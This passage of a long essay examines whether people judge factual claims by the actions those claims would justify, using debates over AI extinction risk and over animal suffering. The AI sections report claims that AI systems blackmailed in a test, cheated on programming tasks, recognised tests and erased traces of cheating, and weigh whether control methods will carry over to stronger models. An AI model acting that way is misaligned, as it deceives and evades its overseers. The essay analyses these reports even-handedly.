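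Alioto seems to have had military enforcement in mind at first, and his two answers are consistent. A treaty might cover every country, while an attack on one man's home could not, so the case for each depends on a different premise about whether it would work. They also differ morally, since states agree to treaties and publish the penalties. But a listener who left after his first answer might have thought both men accepted a link between believing in the danger and approving of the attack.

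### The friend who could not believe it

The forum contributor who objected to the puppies was writing about a conversation with a friend who insisted that nobody could ever build superintelligence. The friend also said that if he thought it was possible, he would want to kill the people working on it. The contributor sensed that the friend was afraid, and took his unspoken reasoning to be that he could not believe superintelligence was possible because he would then feel driven to do unthinkable things.

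If that account is right, the friend was making the inverted inference about his own future conduct, and fear made it persuasive. The account is one person's interpretation of another's feelings, so it can't show how common this is. But it describes a recognisable case of solution aversion, except that the friend had thought of the remedy he feared himself.

The contributor tries to help by disputing the friend's belief that violence would work. The contributor argues that even a large violent campaign would be impractical because it would need more coordination than an international ban, all of it in secret, and adds that a ban could grow out of smaller laws. If this convinced the friend, he would have less to fear from believing that superintelligence is possible, and might be able to look at the same evidence more calmly.

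Someone who seriously thinks a belief would make him dangerous has a practical reason to avoid it, of the kind Rinard defends, and an even better reason to seek help. But neither reason is evidence that engineers will fail.

### Ideas that resemble dangerous ideas

Wyeth concedes that the argument used against him expresses a sensible heuristic, because ideas that incite people to drastic acts are dangerous, and people benefit from something like an immune system that attacks them before they take hold. He thinks this immune system is malfunctioning in the case of AI risk. Most people who take in the whole set of ideas do not become violent, but others reject it at once because it resembles something that would make them violent.

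Judging a claim by the actions it would justify can protect people from harmful ideas, much as an immune system protects the body, but harmful ideas are not always false. A correct recipe for a poison is more dangerous than an incorrect one. This heuristic is therefore a good guide to which ideas people should handle carefully, for example by talking to a level-headed friend before acting, but a poor guide to which are true.

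Judging a factual claim by the actions it would justify can also lead people to reject the wrong belief. Ideas about AI risk become dangerous mainly through the belief that violence would help. People can reject that belief and still keep an open mind about whether AI threatens anyone.

Wyeth's claim that most believers stay peaceful seems correct, since opinions like his are fairly common and attacks are rare. But it doesn't fully address the worry behind the heuristic, because a warning could still push a few people towards violence even if nearly everyone who believes it stays peaceful.

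### What the warnings might do

The critics' best case is that alarming warnings about AI could incite violence. Wes Martin makes it in *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, a May 2026 opinion article in RealClearMarkets. He accepts that questions about AI safety are legitimate, and he counts the heads of AI companies among those who issue alarming warnings. He objects to presenting every advance as a possible extinction, which he thinks unstable people can hear as a call to arms. He quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, who asks how long the people "fueling AI panic" expect to avoid responsibility for the radicalisation it leads to.

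This is a claim about speech and its effects. It could be true whether superintelligence is impossible or somebody will build it in five years.

The case against the man charged in April gives some support to the claim that warnings about AI contribute to violence, since he had apparently been writing about extinction. But his lawyer told reporters that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco. The lawyer also said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures, according to WTOP News. When the lawyer spoke in July, no trial had tested either side's account. Even a complete account of his case could not settle how much the warnings contributed, because that depends on what he would have done without them. Researchers would learn more by checking whether threats against AI companies rise after prominent warnings, or whether violence is more common among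 people who fear AI than among similar people committed to other heated causes.

Yudkowsky replies that leaders should ask their followers to behave and have done so, but that no movement can prevent every act by someone who is mentally ill. He adds that if the danger is real and nobody discusses it for fear of provoking a single attacker, everyone might die.

How strongly to warn about a danger depends on how likely it is. Someone who puts the probability at one in a billion will think the warnings aren't worth even a slight risk of violence, while someone who puts it at one in ten will accept a much higher risk. Martin's argument can't replace a discussion of that probability, just as Quinn's concern for the puppies couldn't replace a discussion of the charity's figures.

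In his debate with Shapira, Alioto said he would not have objected if Yudkowsky had written "sufficient enforcement" instead of mentioning airstrikes, although he agreed that the phrase could include an airstrike. Shapira answered that vague language might produce a treaty with small fines, which a company racing to build superintelligence would happily let its country pay. Yudkowsky wants the threat stated plainly because wars have started when one country misread another's warning. Softer language might reduce the risk of inspiring an attacker, but it might also make a treaty weaker or easier to misunderstand. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about which of these risks matters more.

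Martin's standard applies to the critics' speech too. If alarming words can push an unstable person towards violence, then telling frightened people that violence follows from their beliefs is surely risky. Yudkowsky accuses some supporters of rapid AI development of deliberately taunting his side in this way. He tells young readers that these people would not do it if they thought violence would slow AI down.

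### What conduct shows about belief

A milder complaint, with no reference to violence, is that people who warn of extinction don't act as if they believe it. It can be fair to question someone's sincerity this way. Conduct is evidence of sincerity if a believer would be more likely than a pretender to behave that way.

Being peaceful is almost no evidence that someone's stated belief is insincere. If 999 out of every 1,000 sincere believers are peaceful, and all pretenders are, then learning that someone is peaceful multiplies the odds that he is sincere by 0.999. Yudkowsky gives the example of people in 1945 who expected nuclear weapons to spread and eventually to be used. Their fear gave them reason to build an international system to limit the weapons, and they did that rather than attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it.

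Lawful sacrifices are more informative. Someone who gives up a large salary at an AI company, saying its work is dangerous, probably believes it. But it is harder to infer that those who stay are insincere. Many AI researchers tell themselves that resigning would achieve little because others would replace them, and Yudkowsky, who wishes they would all stop, admits that this is true. Because researchers can be replaced, attacking them is futile, and one who fears AI can stay in his job without being a hypocrite. As with Kucinich, what a belief gives someone reason to do depends on his goals.

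If a prominent campaigner turns out not to believe her own warnings, that has some bearing on whether they are true, but not much. Suppose a listener starts with a credence of 0.1 that AI is a serious threat, which is odds of 1 to 9. He hears the campaigner say that it is, and thinks she is three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. His odds become 3 to 9, and his credence 0.25. If he then learns that she was only trying to raise money and would have said the same thing either way, his credence should return to 0.1.

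He has no reason to lower his estimate of the danger any further unless he thinks she knew something. If she had studied the question carefully and privately concluded that the danger was small, her opinion would be evidence against the danger. Even then, he would have to weigh her opinion against those of others who had studied the question and meant what they said.

### Wanting the danger to be real or unreal

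People have reasons other than violence to wish that the danger were unreal. If AI threatens everyone, that is an argument for regulating it, perhaps through a powerful international body. Yudkowsky claims that opponents of regulation *want* the danger to have unacceptable implications so that they have an excuse to dismiss it. He cites the claim that only a worldwide tyranny could enforce a ban on superintelligence. He answers that some people said the same about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, but countries then slowed their spread for decades without a tyranny.

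The comparison with nuclear weapons is about what a ban on superintelligence would require. If the comparison is bad and a ban would require a tyranny, that would be an excellent reason to oppose the ban, and some people would rather accept a risk of extinction than a tyranny. But the need for a tyranny would not be evidence about how superintelligence would behave.

Yudkowsky gives no direct evidence of what his opponents want, and he admits that he doesn't know why some people with no obvious political motive misunderstand him in the same way. Some opponents may have first believed that AI was safe and opposed regulation for that reason. Tappin and colleagues identified this problem in research on political bias. Campbell and Kay's design would test his claim better. Opponents of regulation could all read the same forecast of danger from AI, with half also reading a proposal for a licensing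 agency and half a proposal for prizes for private safety research.

People can just as easily make the opposite mistake and accept a claim because it would justify an action they want. For example, a photographer who believes that AI companies used her pictures without permission may want those companies shut down, and so quickly accept an argument that their products will kill everyone. Her complaint may be completely justified and deserve compensation, but a company can take people's photographs and still build an AI that endangers no one's life.

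A reader who commented on the Dossier article came close to this. The reader said the movement attacked in the article had valid reasons for its beliefs, then listed fears about surveillance, censorship and governments cutting people off from their money. Those are reasons to restrain AI, and they would be just as good if superintelligence were impossible. The reader doesn't say that they make extinction more likely, but people arguing over whether the movement is right could easily count them as if they did.

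Careers and money can create the same wishes. Yudkowsky says that investors and founders of AI companies have been selected for being blind to the difficulties. But he has spent many years warning of disaster, and would have to admit a public mistake if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Such interests are a reason to check what these people say, as with the shipwright who earns his living from overhauls.

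### When nobody knows what will happen

Scott Alexander, who defended resisting arguments one can't judge, objects to dismissing AI risk as too uncertain to worry about, a conclusion that someone who has noticed all these motives might reach. His Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, from around the time OpenAI released its AI model GPT-4 in 2023, criticizes the claim that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore everything will be fine.

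Alexander is criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, and that we should go ahead with it. Cowen's argument is partly advice about what to do, and a person can recommend going ahead with something without being sure that it is safe. But Cowen also called extinction a distant possibility "just like every other future", and Alexander asks how he can justify calling it "distant".

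Alexander imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and that uncertainty would not be reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is killing us, would not reduce the danger to 1 per cent, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

Past cases don't settle the matter either, because people can choose different ones. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, which suggests that AI will be harmless. But by Alexander's rough count, a more intelligent species has followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out every time. Anyone who relies on either record has to explain why AI resembles those cases more than the others.

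Astral Codex Ten is less convincing when it says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. AI might kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little. A person who knew nothing about AI could not give each outcome 50 per cent, because only one can happen and the probabilities would add up to 150 per cent. The answer also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which is Alexander's own objection to counting scenarios. Ignorance therefore doesn't justify a 50 per cent probability of extinction, though it doesn't justify confidence in safety either.

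### Judging the danger by evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise the argument that AI will cause human extinction without relying on the actions it would justify. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and say at the start that critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. They therefore have an obvious interest in the answer, but readers can check their argument.

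*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that current training methods produce AIs with aims very unlike ours, and that once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those aims. Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes no testable predictions about current AIs. They wrote in November 2025 that we rarely, if ever, catch an AI plotting to kill everyone, even though millions of people use AIs every day.

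Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of what it wants, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. If an AI would be equally polite to users whether its aims were kind or secretly hostile, its politeness doesn't change the odds of either. Barnett and colleagues reply that people could say this about anyone. A colleague who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody suspects poison without a particular reason.

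Both sides have a point. Politeness can neither refute nor support the theory of hidden aims, so any support has to come from elsewhere. The charge that a theory is untestable is serious because it concerns the evidence, but a theory that nobody can test yet may still be true.

Yudkowsky and Soares look for some of that support in evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had more children, but it produced creatures with many other desires, including a taste for ice cream. They expect training to be just as unpredictable. Barnett and colleagues think this is a bad analogy. Evolution can affect an animal's mind only through its genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They think training is more like bringing up a child. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest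 will very probably come to condemn it too.

The book's online appendix also lists bad behaviour by real AIs, including blackmail in a test and regular cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues object that these faults are very human and that they are rare. The claim that they are rare needs supporting numbers, but so does the list, because it doesn't show how often the same AIs behaved well.

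Yudkowsky also says that the latest AIs can usually tell when someone is testing them, and may hide what they have done, for instance by removing the traces after cheating on a programming test. He adds that Claude Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, has found critical security flaws in every operating system and web browser, and that people would have dismissed this as fantasy in 2024.

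These findings bear on different parts of the question. For everyone to die as the book describes, somebody has to build an AI that could overpower humanity, its aims have to lead it to do so, and its developers have to fail to correct it in time. A reader might give the first a probability of 0.8, the second 0.5 if the first is true, and the third 0.5 if both are true. Her probability for the whole story would then be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2. The table shows how she might respond to each piece of evidence separately. All the figures are invented.

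| Evidence | What it bears on | Change | New credence in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos found flaws in all major software | Whether anyone will build a powerful enough AI | 0.8 rises to 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Training resembles upbringing more than evolution | Whether its aims would be deadly | 0.5 falls to 0.1 | 0.04 |
| AIs notice tests and hide cheating | Whether developers would fail to correct it | 0.5 rises to 0.7 | 0.28 |

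The finding about Mythos makes the least difference here, even though it sounds the most alarming, because this reader already expected somebody to build a very powerful AI. A reader who had given that a probability of 0.1 might change her mind much more. Both readers can fill in their tables without first deciding whether a treaty would be wise or regulation oppressive.

The most useful disagreement between the two sides is over whether experience with weaker AIs will teach developers to control stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stage in which AIs can sometimes resist control but could not defeat humanity. They expect developers to find and fix problems during that stage, as OpenAI did between its early models and GPT-5, which follows instructions far better. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will lack the experience they need when the danger is greatest, because a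 method developed on AIs too weak to defeat humanity will have to work the first time on one that could, with no chance to practise on such an AI beforehand.

If a method that stops one model from cheating usually keeps working in more capable successors, that is evidence for Barnett and colleagues' view. If the cheating keeps coming back in forms that are harder to detect, that is evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Testers have to check this again with each new model, and they can't rely only on tests that the model recognises.

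## Arguments about animal suffering

Most people eat animals, so they have a motive for doubting that animals suffer much. René Descartes noticed in 1649 that his own theory of animals would spare meat eaters any guilt, but his letters suggest that he held the theory for other reasons.

### Descartes and the "suspicion of crime"

Descartes thought that animals are machines and do not think. In December 1648 Henry More, a Cambridge philosopher who greatly admired him, wrote to protest. More called the opinion "deadly and murderous" (translated in Cohen 1936, *Descartes and Henry More on the Beast-Machine*). He asked how parrots could imitate voices if they did not hear them, and why a hungry dog that has stolen food sneaks away with its head down.

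More also guesses that Descartes wanted to prove that human souls are immortal, a motive unrelated to eating meat. The proof assumes that no body can think, so anything that thinks must have a separate, immortal soul. If dogs think, their souls must be immortal too. More says that Descartes described animals as machines to avoid that conclusion.

Descartes replied on 5 February 1649, in a letter included in his *Correspondence*. He admits that nobody can prove that animals don't think, because we cannot see into their hearts, so he argues only about what is most probable. The argument for animal thought is that animals have eyes, ears and tongues like ours, so they probably feel as we do. Against this, he argues that convulsions show a body can move violently without the mind, and that since craftsmen can build machines that move by themselves, nature can presumably build better ones. His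 main argument is that no animal has ever used real speech. Dogs and horses can express fear or hunger, but not thoughts, which even the stupidest people can express.

He then says he is omitting his other reasons to save space, and explains that he denies thought to animals but does not deny them life, or sensation so far as it depends on a bodily organ. He remarks only afterwards that his opinion is kind to people, since it frees anyone who eats meat or slaughters an animal from "even a suspicion of crime".

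Descartes offers the remark as a further attraction of his view, not as evidence for it. He makes it after finishing his list of reasons, to answer More's charge of cruelty, which was a complaint about the opinion's consequences. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, reconstructs Descartes's case as an argument about probability. Its premises are that mechanical causes can explain what animals do, that they best explain even apparently reasoned behaviour, and that we should not assume souls that explain nothing. None of these premises is about food. Descartes may still have found the arguments more convincing because he liked what followed from them, but we can't establish that from the letter.

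One of his reasons looks more suspicious, because here he does reject a claim for what would follow from it. He thinks it less likely that worms, flies and caterpillars all have immortal souls than that they move like machines. But this consequence is a supposed fact about flies rather than an action, and he rejects it because he finds it improbable rather than unwelcome. The form of the argument is sound, but its premise that whatever thinks must have an immortal soul is weak. Anyone who drops that premise can accept that flies feel things without making them immortal. More chose instead to accept that flies have immortal souls. He suggested that a storehouse of spirits might supply these souls, and conceded that this was easier to talk about than to prove.

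The theory would clear meat eaters of wrongdoing only if it denies animals pain as well as thought, and scholars disagree about whether it does. Newman thinks Descartes denied animals any form of consciousness. Cottingham, in *Brute to the Brutes*, points out that explaining an animal's movements mechanically does not strictly entail that it has no soul.

### Lions and gazelles

People who object to eating meat are often told that lions eat gazelles. The argument is that if animal suffering mattered, we would have to keep predators away from their prey, and since that is absurd, animal suffering doesn't matter.

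Written out like the argument for pardoning the Birmingham Six, the reasoning that leads to the absurd duty is this.

1. *Factual claim.* Gazelles suffer when lions kill them.
2. *Means premise.* People could reduce that suffering by stopping the lions.
3. *Moral premise.* Anyone who can prevent suffering is required to prevent it, whatever causes it.
4. *Conclusion.* People ought to stop the lions.

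Someone who rejects the conclusion has to give up at least one premise, but hardly anyone who makes this objection doubts that gazelles suffer. The objection depends on their suffering, because if gazelles felt nothing, nobody would have thought of a duty to protect them from lions. The objection casts doubt on the moral premise instead. The means premise is doubtful too, since gazelles without predators might multiply until they starved.

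The objection also does not address the usual argument against factory farms, which is that nobody should *cause* enormous suffering for minor benefits. That principle does not cover suffering caused by lions. A person can think it wrong to push people into rivers without thinking that everyone must patrol the banks. To defend meat this way, the objector must also claim that people may cause any suffering they have no duty to prevent, and that would excuse pushing people into rivers.

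The objection still has some force against anyone who says that suffering is equally bad wherever it occurs and that we must always reduce it when we can. They have to explain what their view implies for gazelles. Some accept part of the conclusion and look for modest measures, such as less painful ways of controlling insect pests. Others say that the gazelle's suffering is bad and would be a reason to help if anybody knew how to help safely. A third group gives up the demanding principle. All three groups can still believe that gazelles suffer.

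### Insects and absurd conclusions

The objection now comes up in discussions of insects, where the number of animals makes it more dramatic. In an online debate about insect welfare, one commenter argued that concern for such small animals leads to absurd conclusions, such as that everything humanity has ever done for moral reasons is meaningless compared with improving the lives of insects. He thought most people could see that this line of thought was not fruitful. He also asked why anyone who worried about insects should not also worry about mites, earthworms and krill.

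He says that people have no reasonable alternative to politely ignoring the suffering of quintillions of insects, worms and mites. This seems to grant that they suffer, and he doesn't say that insects feel nothing. He rejects a duty to give up human welfare for their sake, which is a moral position he can hold whatever biologists discover.

Other participants noticed that his conclusion also assumes that people can help insects. If nobody can, helping them cannot be more important than everything else people do. He answered that people could certainly help insects, but that doing so would almost always leave human beings somewhat worse off. One critic listed objections that would have addressed the evidence, such as that the usual signs of insect sentience are unreliable, or that most insects don't show them.

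Another participant defended the appeal to absurdity by comparing the argument to Pascal's mugging, since multiplying a small chance of insect sentience by quintillions of insects also produces a huge number. This similarity is a reason to doubt that people should always act on such calculations, but not a reason to lower the estimated number of insects or the probability that they are sentient. Unlike the mugger, who can invent any number he likes, biologists can estimate how many insects there are and look for evidence that they feel pain.

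### Fischer on animal-friendly results

The philosopher Bob Fischer has given the fullest reply to this kind of objection. Between 2021 and 2022 he worked on the Moral Weight Project at Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies how to do the most good with limited resources. The project tried to compare how much welfare different animals are capable of.

In *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results*, Fischer asks whether a shocking result would, by itself, be a reason to think that the researchers had made a mistake. His example concerns an animal's *welfare range*, which is the difference between the best and worst states of welfare it can be in. Suppose the researchers' method showed that chickens and humans have roughly the same range, so that a chicken's worst moment could be about as bad as a person's. Fischer calls this the Equality Result, though he does not claim that it is true.

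The method assumes hedonism, the theory that only pleasant experiences are good for an individual and only unpleasant ones are bad. It also assumes that, since nobody can directly measure how intense a chicken's pain is, the best available guide is a set of other capacities that might correlate with intensity.

#### Shooting the messenger

Some people would reject the Equality Result because of what it would require. Utilitarians hold that we should do whatever produces the most total welfare. If they are right and chickens matter as much as the result suggests, a great deal of charity that now goes to people should probably go to animals.

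Fischer says that rejecting the result for this reason unfairly singles it out, because it has no practical implications on its own. It has them only when combined with a moral theory such as utilitarianism and many factual assumptions about what money can achieve, and these deserve just as much suspicion.

He thinks utilitarianism is more responsible for this conclusion than the Equality Result is. The theory judges only outcomes, counts only welfare, forbids favouring one's own species, and adds everyone's welfare together, so animals carry great weight because there are so many of them. An invented example shows how little the Equality Result contributes. Suppose a donor can spend the same money to spare either one person or 1,000 hens a bad month, where "bad" means equally far down each individual's own welfare range. If hens have the same range as people, the hens' benefit counts 1,000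 times as much. If a hen's range is a hundredth of a person's, the hens' benefit still counts ten times as much. A utilitarian should choose the person only if a hen's range is less than a thousandth of a person's.

#### Blaming the weakest premise

Fischer then considers a careful opponent, who would say that all the premises may deserve scrutiny, but that we have good evidence for utilitarianism and the factual assumptions, and much less for the Equality Result. On this view, when the premises together lead to something unbelievable, we should reject the least well-confirmed one.

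This is a respectable argument. In the shrimp example, the donor's certainty that he had no duty counted mainly against the premise he was least sure of. Fischer gives three replies, some better than others.

He first objects that the argument is circular. Part of the evidence for utilitarianism is that it agrees with common intuitions about right and wrong. If it agrees with them only when we assume that animals have much smaller welfare ranges than people, then nobody can use that agreement to show that animals' ranges are small. In terms of the shrimp example, the premises are not independent. Someone who learned that hens can suffer as much as people should become less confident in utilitarianism, because the theory would then clash with intuitions it had seemed to fit.

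This reply works against people who came to utilitarianism through their intuitions. Fischer concedes in a footnote that it doesn't apply to people who support the theory on other grounds, such as views about what rationality requires.

Next he says that the argument casts doubt on a broadly empirical conclusion because of a moral one, a kind of reasoning we would not accept elsewhere. For example, it would be perverse to deny that people are dying of preventable diseases just because admitting it might mean we have strenuous duties to give aid.

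The opponent can reply that hospitals and governments record deaths from preventable disease, so that claim is very well confirmed and wouldn't be rejected under the rule about blaming the weakest premise. A fairer comparison would use a claim with little evidence behind it, and with that change Fischer's comparison succeeds. Suppose a sailor reports fever on a remote island that keeps no records. A relief expedition would be ruinously expensive, and the people who would have to pay for it feel sure they can't owe that much. Their feeling is still no evidence of how many islanders are ill, since they would feel the same if the whole island were dying.

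His last reply is that if radical implications are the problem, utilitarianism is most likely to be at fault, and the hen example shows why he is right. A donor who was certain that utilitarianism was true, that the charity's figures were correct and that he needn't help the hens would have to conclude that a hen's range is less than a thousandth of a person's. The donor's belief that he needn't help would count just as much against a hen having a hundredth of a person's range as against it having an equal range, so it gives him no objection specific to the Equality Result.

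Like the donor with the shrimp, he would have trouble reaching that verdict without knowing how much the animals can suffer. People who reject utilitarianism can reach it without knowing anything about hens, for example because they think people should help those close to them first. But they have already rejected one of the premises that led from the Equality Result to the radical conclusion, so they don't need to deny the result as well.

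Fischer's position therefore survives the objection, although the preventable deaths are less help to him than he supposes.

#### Doubts that are not about the implications

People can also doubt the Equality Result for reasons unrelated to charity budgets, such as thinking that hedonism is the wrong theory of welfare. Fischer agrees that anyone with good reason to hold a conflicting theory has good reason to disbelieve the result. A theory has to say what welfare is before anyone can look for it, so a welfare range is not a plain physical fact like body temperature. But Fischer thinks that once the theory is fixed, differences in welfare range between species should depend on differences in the animals.

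Changing the theory of welfare may not help as much as people expect. Some theories measure an animal's welfare by how well it meets its own species' standards of flourishing, or by what proportion of its desires it satisfies. On these theories, a chicken can do as well or as badly as a person.

Others find it incredible that a chicken could suffer as intensely as they can. Fischer does not trust this intuition because nobody ever finds out whether a guess about a chicken's pain was right. A weather forecaster's hunches, by contrast, improve because she finds out the next day whether it rained. Fischer also suggests that because people have many kinds of feeling that chickens lack, such as grief for a friend, they may confuse having more kinds of pain with having worse pain. Or, because they can't imagine being a chicken, they may infer that its pain must be very different from theirs, and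 then assume that different means milder.

Fischer adds that equally intense pain in chickens and people would not be surprising if pain evolved to do certain jobs, such as signalling how serious a threat is. A cleverer animal could then have worse pains at the top of its scale, or the same scale with finer divisions, so that a person distinguishes 99 grades of pain where a chicken distinguishes 3. If pain instead evolved to teach animals what to avoid, chickens might need stronger pains than we do, because they can't reason about the future. He presents these as possibilities, which are enough to discourage a hasty dismissal but don't show that chickens suffer as much as people. His point about unchecked intuitions applies equally to anyone who feels sure that they do.

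### Whether eating animals changes what people think of their minds

Fischer distrusts intuitions about chickens partly because people seem to attribute less of a mind to an animal once they see it as food. Psychologists have tested this in several ways.

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave participants either dried beef or dried nuts to eat, then asked about their moral concern for animals and about the moral status and mental states of a cow. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also reduced belief that the cow had the mental states needed to suffer, but only indirectly, through its effect on other judgments.

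The design separates wishes from evidence well, because eating a snack provides no evidence about cows. If the researchers gave out the snacks at random, neither prior beliefs nor guesses about the source can explain a difference between the groups. However, the clearest differences were in moral judgments, and deciding that a cow matters less is not a factual mistake in the way that deciding it feels less is.

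Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals*, chose an animal that their participants had no interest in eating. They divided 80 Americans into four groups and told them about Bennett's tree kangaroo, which they described as found only in Papua New Guinea. One group read only a description of the animal. Another read that storms often knock it out of trees and kill it. A third read that local people collect and eat the kangaroos killed in this way, and a fourth read that local people hunt and eat tree kangaroos. Everyone then rated how much a tree kangaroo would suffer if harmed, on a scale from 1 to 10.

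The two groups who read about people eating the kangaroo thought it would suffer less than the group who read only the description. Whether the local people hunted it or picked it up dead made no detectable difference, and merely reading that storms kill it had no detectable effect either. So the idea of the kangaroo as food, not its death or anybody's guilt, lowered the ratings.

Bratanova and colleagues deliberately left their participants with little to feel guilty about, and they don't explain the result by motive. They suggest that thinking of an animal as food draws attention to features such as tenderness and flavour, and away from its capacity to suffer. That would be a bias but not the inverted inference, since the participants weren't defending what they themselves ate. A more charitable explanation is that people who think humans mostly eat the duller animals could treat "the locals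 eat it" as a small clue to what an unfamiliar animal is like.

Fischer cites this experiment as showing that the label also made people think the animal less deserving of moral concern, but the evidence for that is weaker. In a direct comparison between the food groups and the others, the difference in moral concern was small enough that chance alone would produce it about one time in ten. Bratanova and colleagues found a clear effect only when they traced it through the ratings of suffering.

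In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues asked 71 Australian students to rate 32 animals on ten mental capacities, including pain, fear, memory and planning, and to say whether they would eat each one. After excluding eight vegetarians, they found that students tended to attribute less mind to the animals they considered more edible (a correlation of –0.42). But the causation could easily run the other way, with people declining to eat animals that they already think have minds. Ratings of mind correlated even more strongly with how wrong students thought it would be to eat the animal (0.80), as one would expect if people worry more about eating creatures that can suffer.

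In their second study, 66 meat eaters each saw a picture of a cow and a picture of a sheep in a field. Participants read that one animal would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time eating grass, and that the other would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the grazing animal's mental capacities 4.30 on average and the other's 4.08.

Adults already know what happens to cows, so the text about the abattoir gave them no new information about a cow's mind. That makes this a better test than the tree kangaroo. The difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, though, and the order of the questions could have produced it. Participants always rated the grazing animal first and the one bound for the abattoir last, after another task. Half saw the cow first and half the sheep, which rules out a difference between cows and sheep,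 but not a tendency to give lower ratings as the session went on.

In a third study, participants who expected to eat meat soon afterwards attributed less mental capacity to animals, and doing so seemed to reduce their discomfort. Of these experiments, this one is most like the lottery suggested earlier for burglary figures, because it changes what people want to be true about an animal without giving them any information about the animal.

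Later extensions of this work have had broadly similar results. Research on diet suggests that the desire to eat meat only partly explains why meat eaters credit animals with less mental ability. *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* (2024) found that vegetarians and vegans credit animals in general with more mental ability and moral standing than meat eaters do, including animals that people tend to dislike. Denying minds to animals they would never eat does not help meat eaters justify their diet. Vegetarians also liked many of the unpopular animals more, so perhaps some people give up meat because they are fond of animals and think well of their minds.

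Together, the experiments make it likely that eating meat, or expecting to, somewhat lowers people's estimates of animals' mental capacities. They do not measure the mental capacities cows actually have. If meat eaters would doubt that cows suffer whether or not cows do, their doubt is not evidence either way.

### The suspicion in the other direction

People who care about animals also have conclusions they would like to be true. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, a critique by someone who runs a human welfare charity, argues that Fischer's project favoured animals at four important points. Any such bias would matter in practice because the careers organisation 80,000 Hours relied on the project's figures when it decided to list factory farming among the world's most pressing problems.

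The critic says first that the researchers were either animal advocates or at best neutral, and that he could find nobody on the team who had publicly doubted that animals matter a great deal. The other three points concern the method:

- By assuming hedonism, the project may have raised the animals' figures by a factor of between 1.5 and 10.
- By giving little weight to the number of neurons in an animal's brain, it may have raised them by a factor of 1.5 to 5. A pig has about 200 times fewer neurons than a person, but the project's middle estimate gave pigs about half a person's welfare range.
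- By counting anxious or fearful behaviour in a pig as the equal of anxiety or fear in a person, it may have raised them by a factor of 2 to 10. The critic admits that this range is a guess.

He calculates that different choices at some or all of these points could have made the estimates between 5 and 500 times lower. He says he isn't arguing that any of the choices was wrong.

Fischer replied that whether they were wrong is the question that matters, and that describing a choice as friendly to animals doesn't answer it. If the project should have given more weight to neurons, somebody needs to explain why, and how much more. He added that even a 20 per cent credence that animals have no welfare range at all would not cut the estimates tenfold. (By itself it would cut them by about a fifth.)

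Meat eaters are entitled to make the same reply. Someone who says chickens barely suffer may have a motive for saying it and still be right. Lowering an estimate because it favours animals is as much a mistake as lowering it because acting on it would be expensive.

But a suspicion can be a good reason to check something without being evidence about the answer. Fischer, who has worked largely on animal issues for about twelve years, has acknowledged that he is not above motivated reasoning. He pointed to three choices that went against animals. The project treated human beings as having every capacity on its list, so no animal could have a larger range than ours. It gave animals no credit for capacities that nobody had studied. And it gave considerable weight to features of the nervous system that, in his view, made the differences between species implausibly large. That makes three methodological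 choices in each direction, though the critic thinks the three against animals made less difference to the result.

The best way to settle the matter would be to put one or two sceptics on the research team, as the critic himself suggests. Fischer says he would want some reason to think that a different team would find chickens' pain much less intense. A team with different sympathies could show whether there is such a reason.

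### Looking for signs of sentience

None of these arguments can replace evidence about the animals. For insects and crustaceans, researchers mostly look for behaviour that would be more likely if the animal felt something than if it didn't. For example, they check whether it nurses its wounds, medicates itself, behaves differently after being given a painkiller or anaesthetic, or tolerates harm for a large enough reward.

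Descartes's argument explains why some of these signs are better than others. He held that a mind or a mechanism can produce the same movement, as when we raise a hand to protect our head before we have thought about it. A bee's jerk away from a hot surface is weak evidence of pain, because a simple reflex would produce the same movement. Suppose a bee avoids a hot feeder when a cool one offers equally sweet sugar water, but lands on the hot one when its sugar water is much sweeter. A fixed reflex could not produce that pattern. The bee seems to be weighing the heat against the sugar, and one function of pain might be to make such weighing possible.

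Even so, a mechanism more complicated than a reflex might do the weighing without any feeling. How much the finding should change someone's view therefore depends on how likely they think that is. Someone with a credence of 0.2 that bees feel pain, who thinks the behaviour is twice as likely if they do, should raise that credence to about 0.33. If the same bees also groomed an injured leg, and that too was twice as likely if they feel pain, the credence should rise to 0.5. The second increase is justified only if the two signs are independent. If one painless mechanism would produce both behaviours, finding the second adds little evidence.

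Descartes would not have been persuaded, because he accepted only speech as a certain sign of thought. Henry More objected that babies don't speak either. Descartes answered that babies share the nature of adults, who do speak, but that answer relies on evidence other than speech. If similarity of nature counts as evidence, so does the similarity between a crab's nerves and ours, and the question is how strong that evidence is.

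This also answers the commenter who asked why anyone should stop at insects. Where to stop depends on whether the animals can feel, not on how inconvenient it would be to go further. Nobody has looked for evidence of feeling in many mites and worms, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that they can't feel. How likely we think it is that they feel should still depend on their anatomy and their relation to better-studied species.

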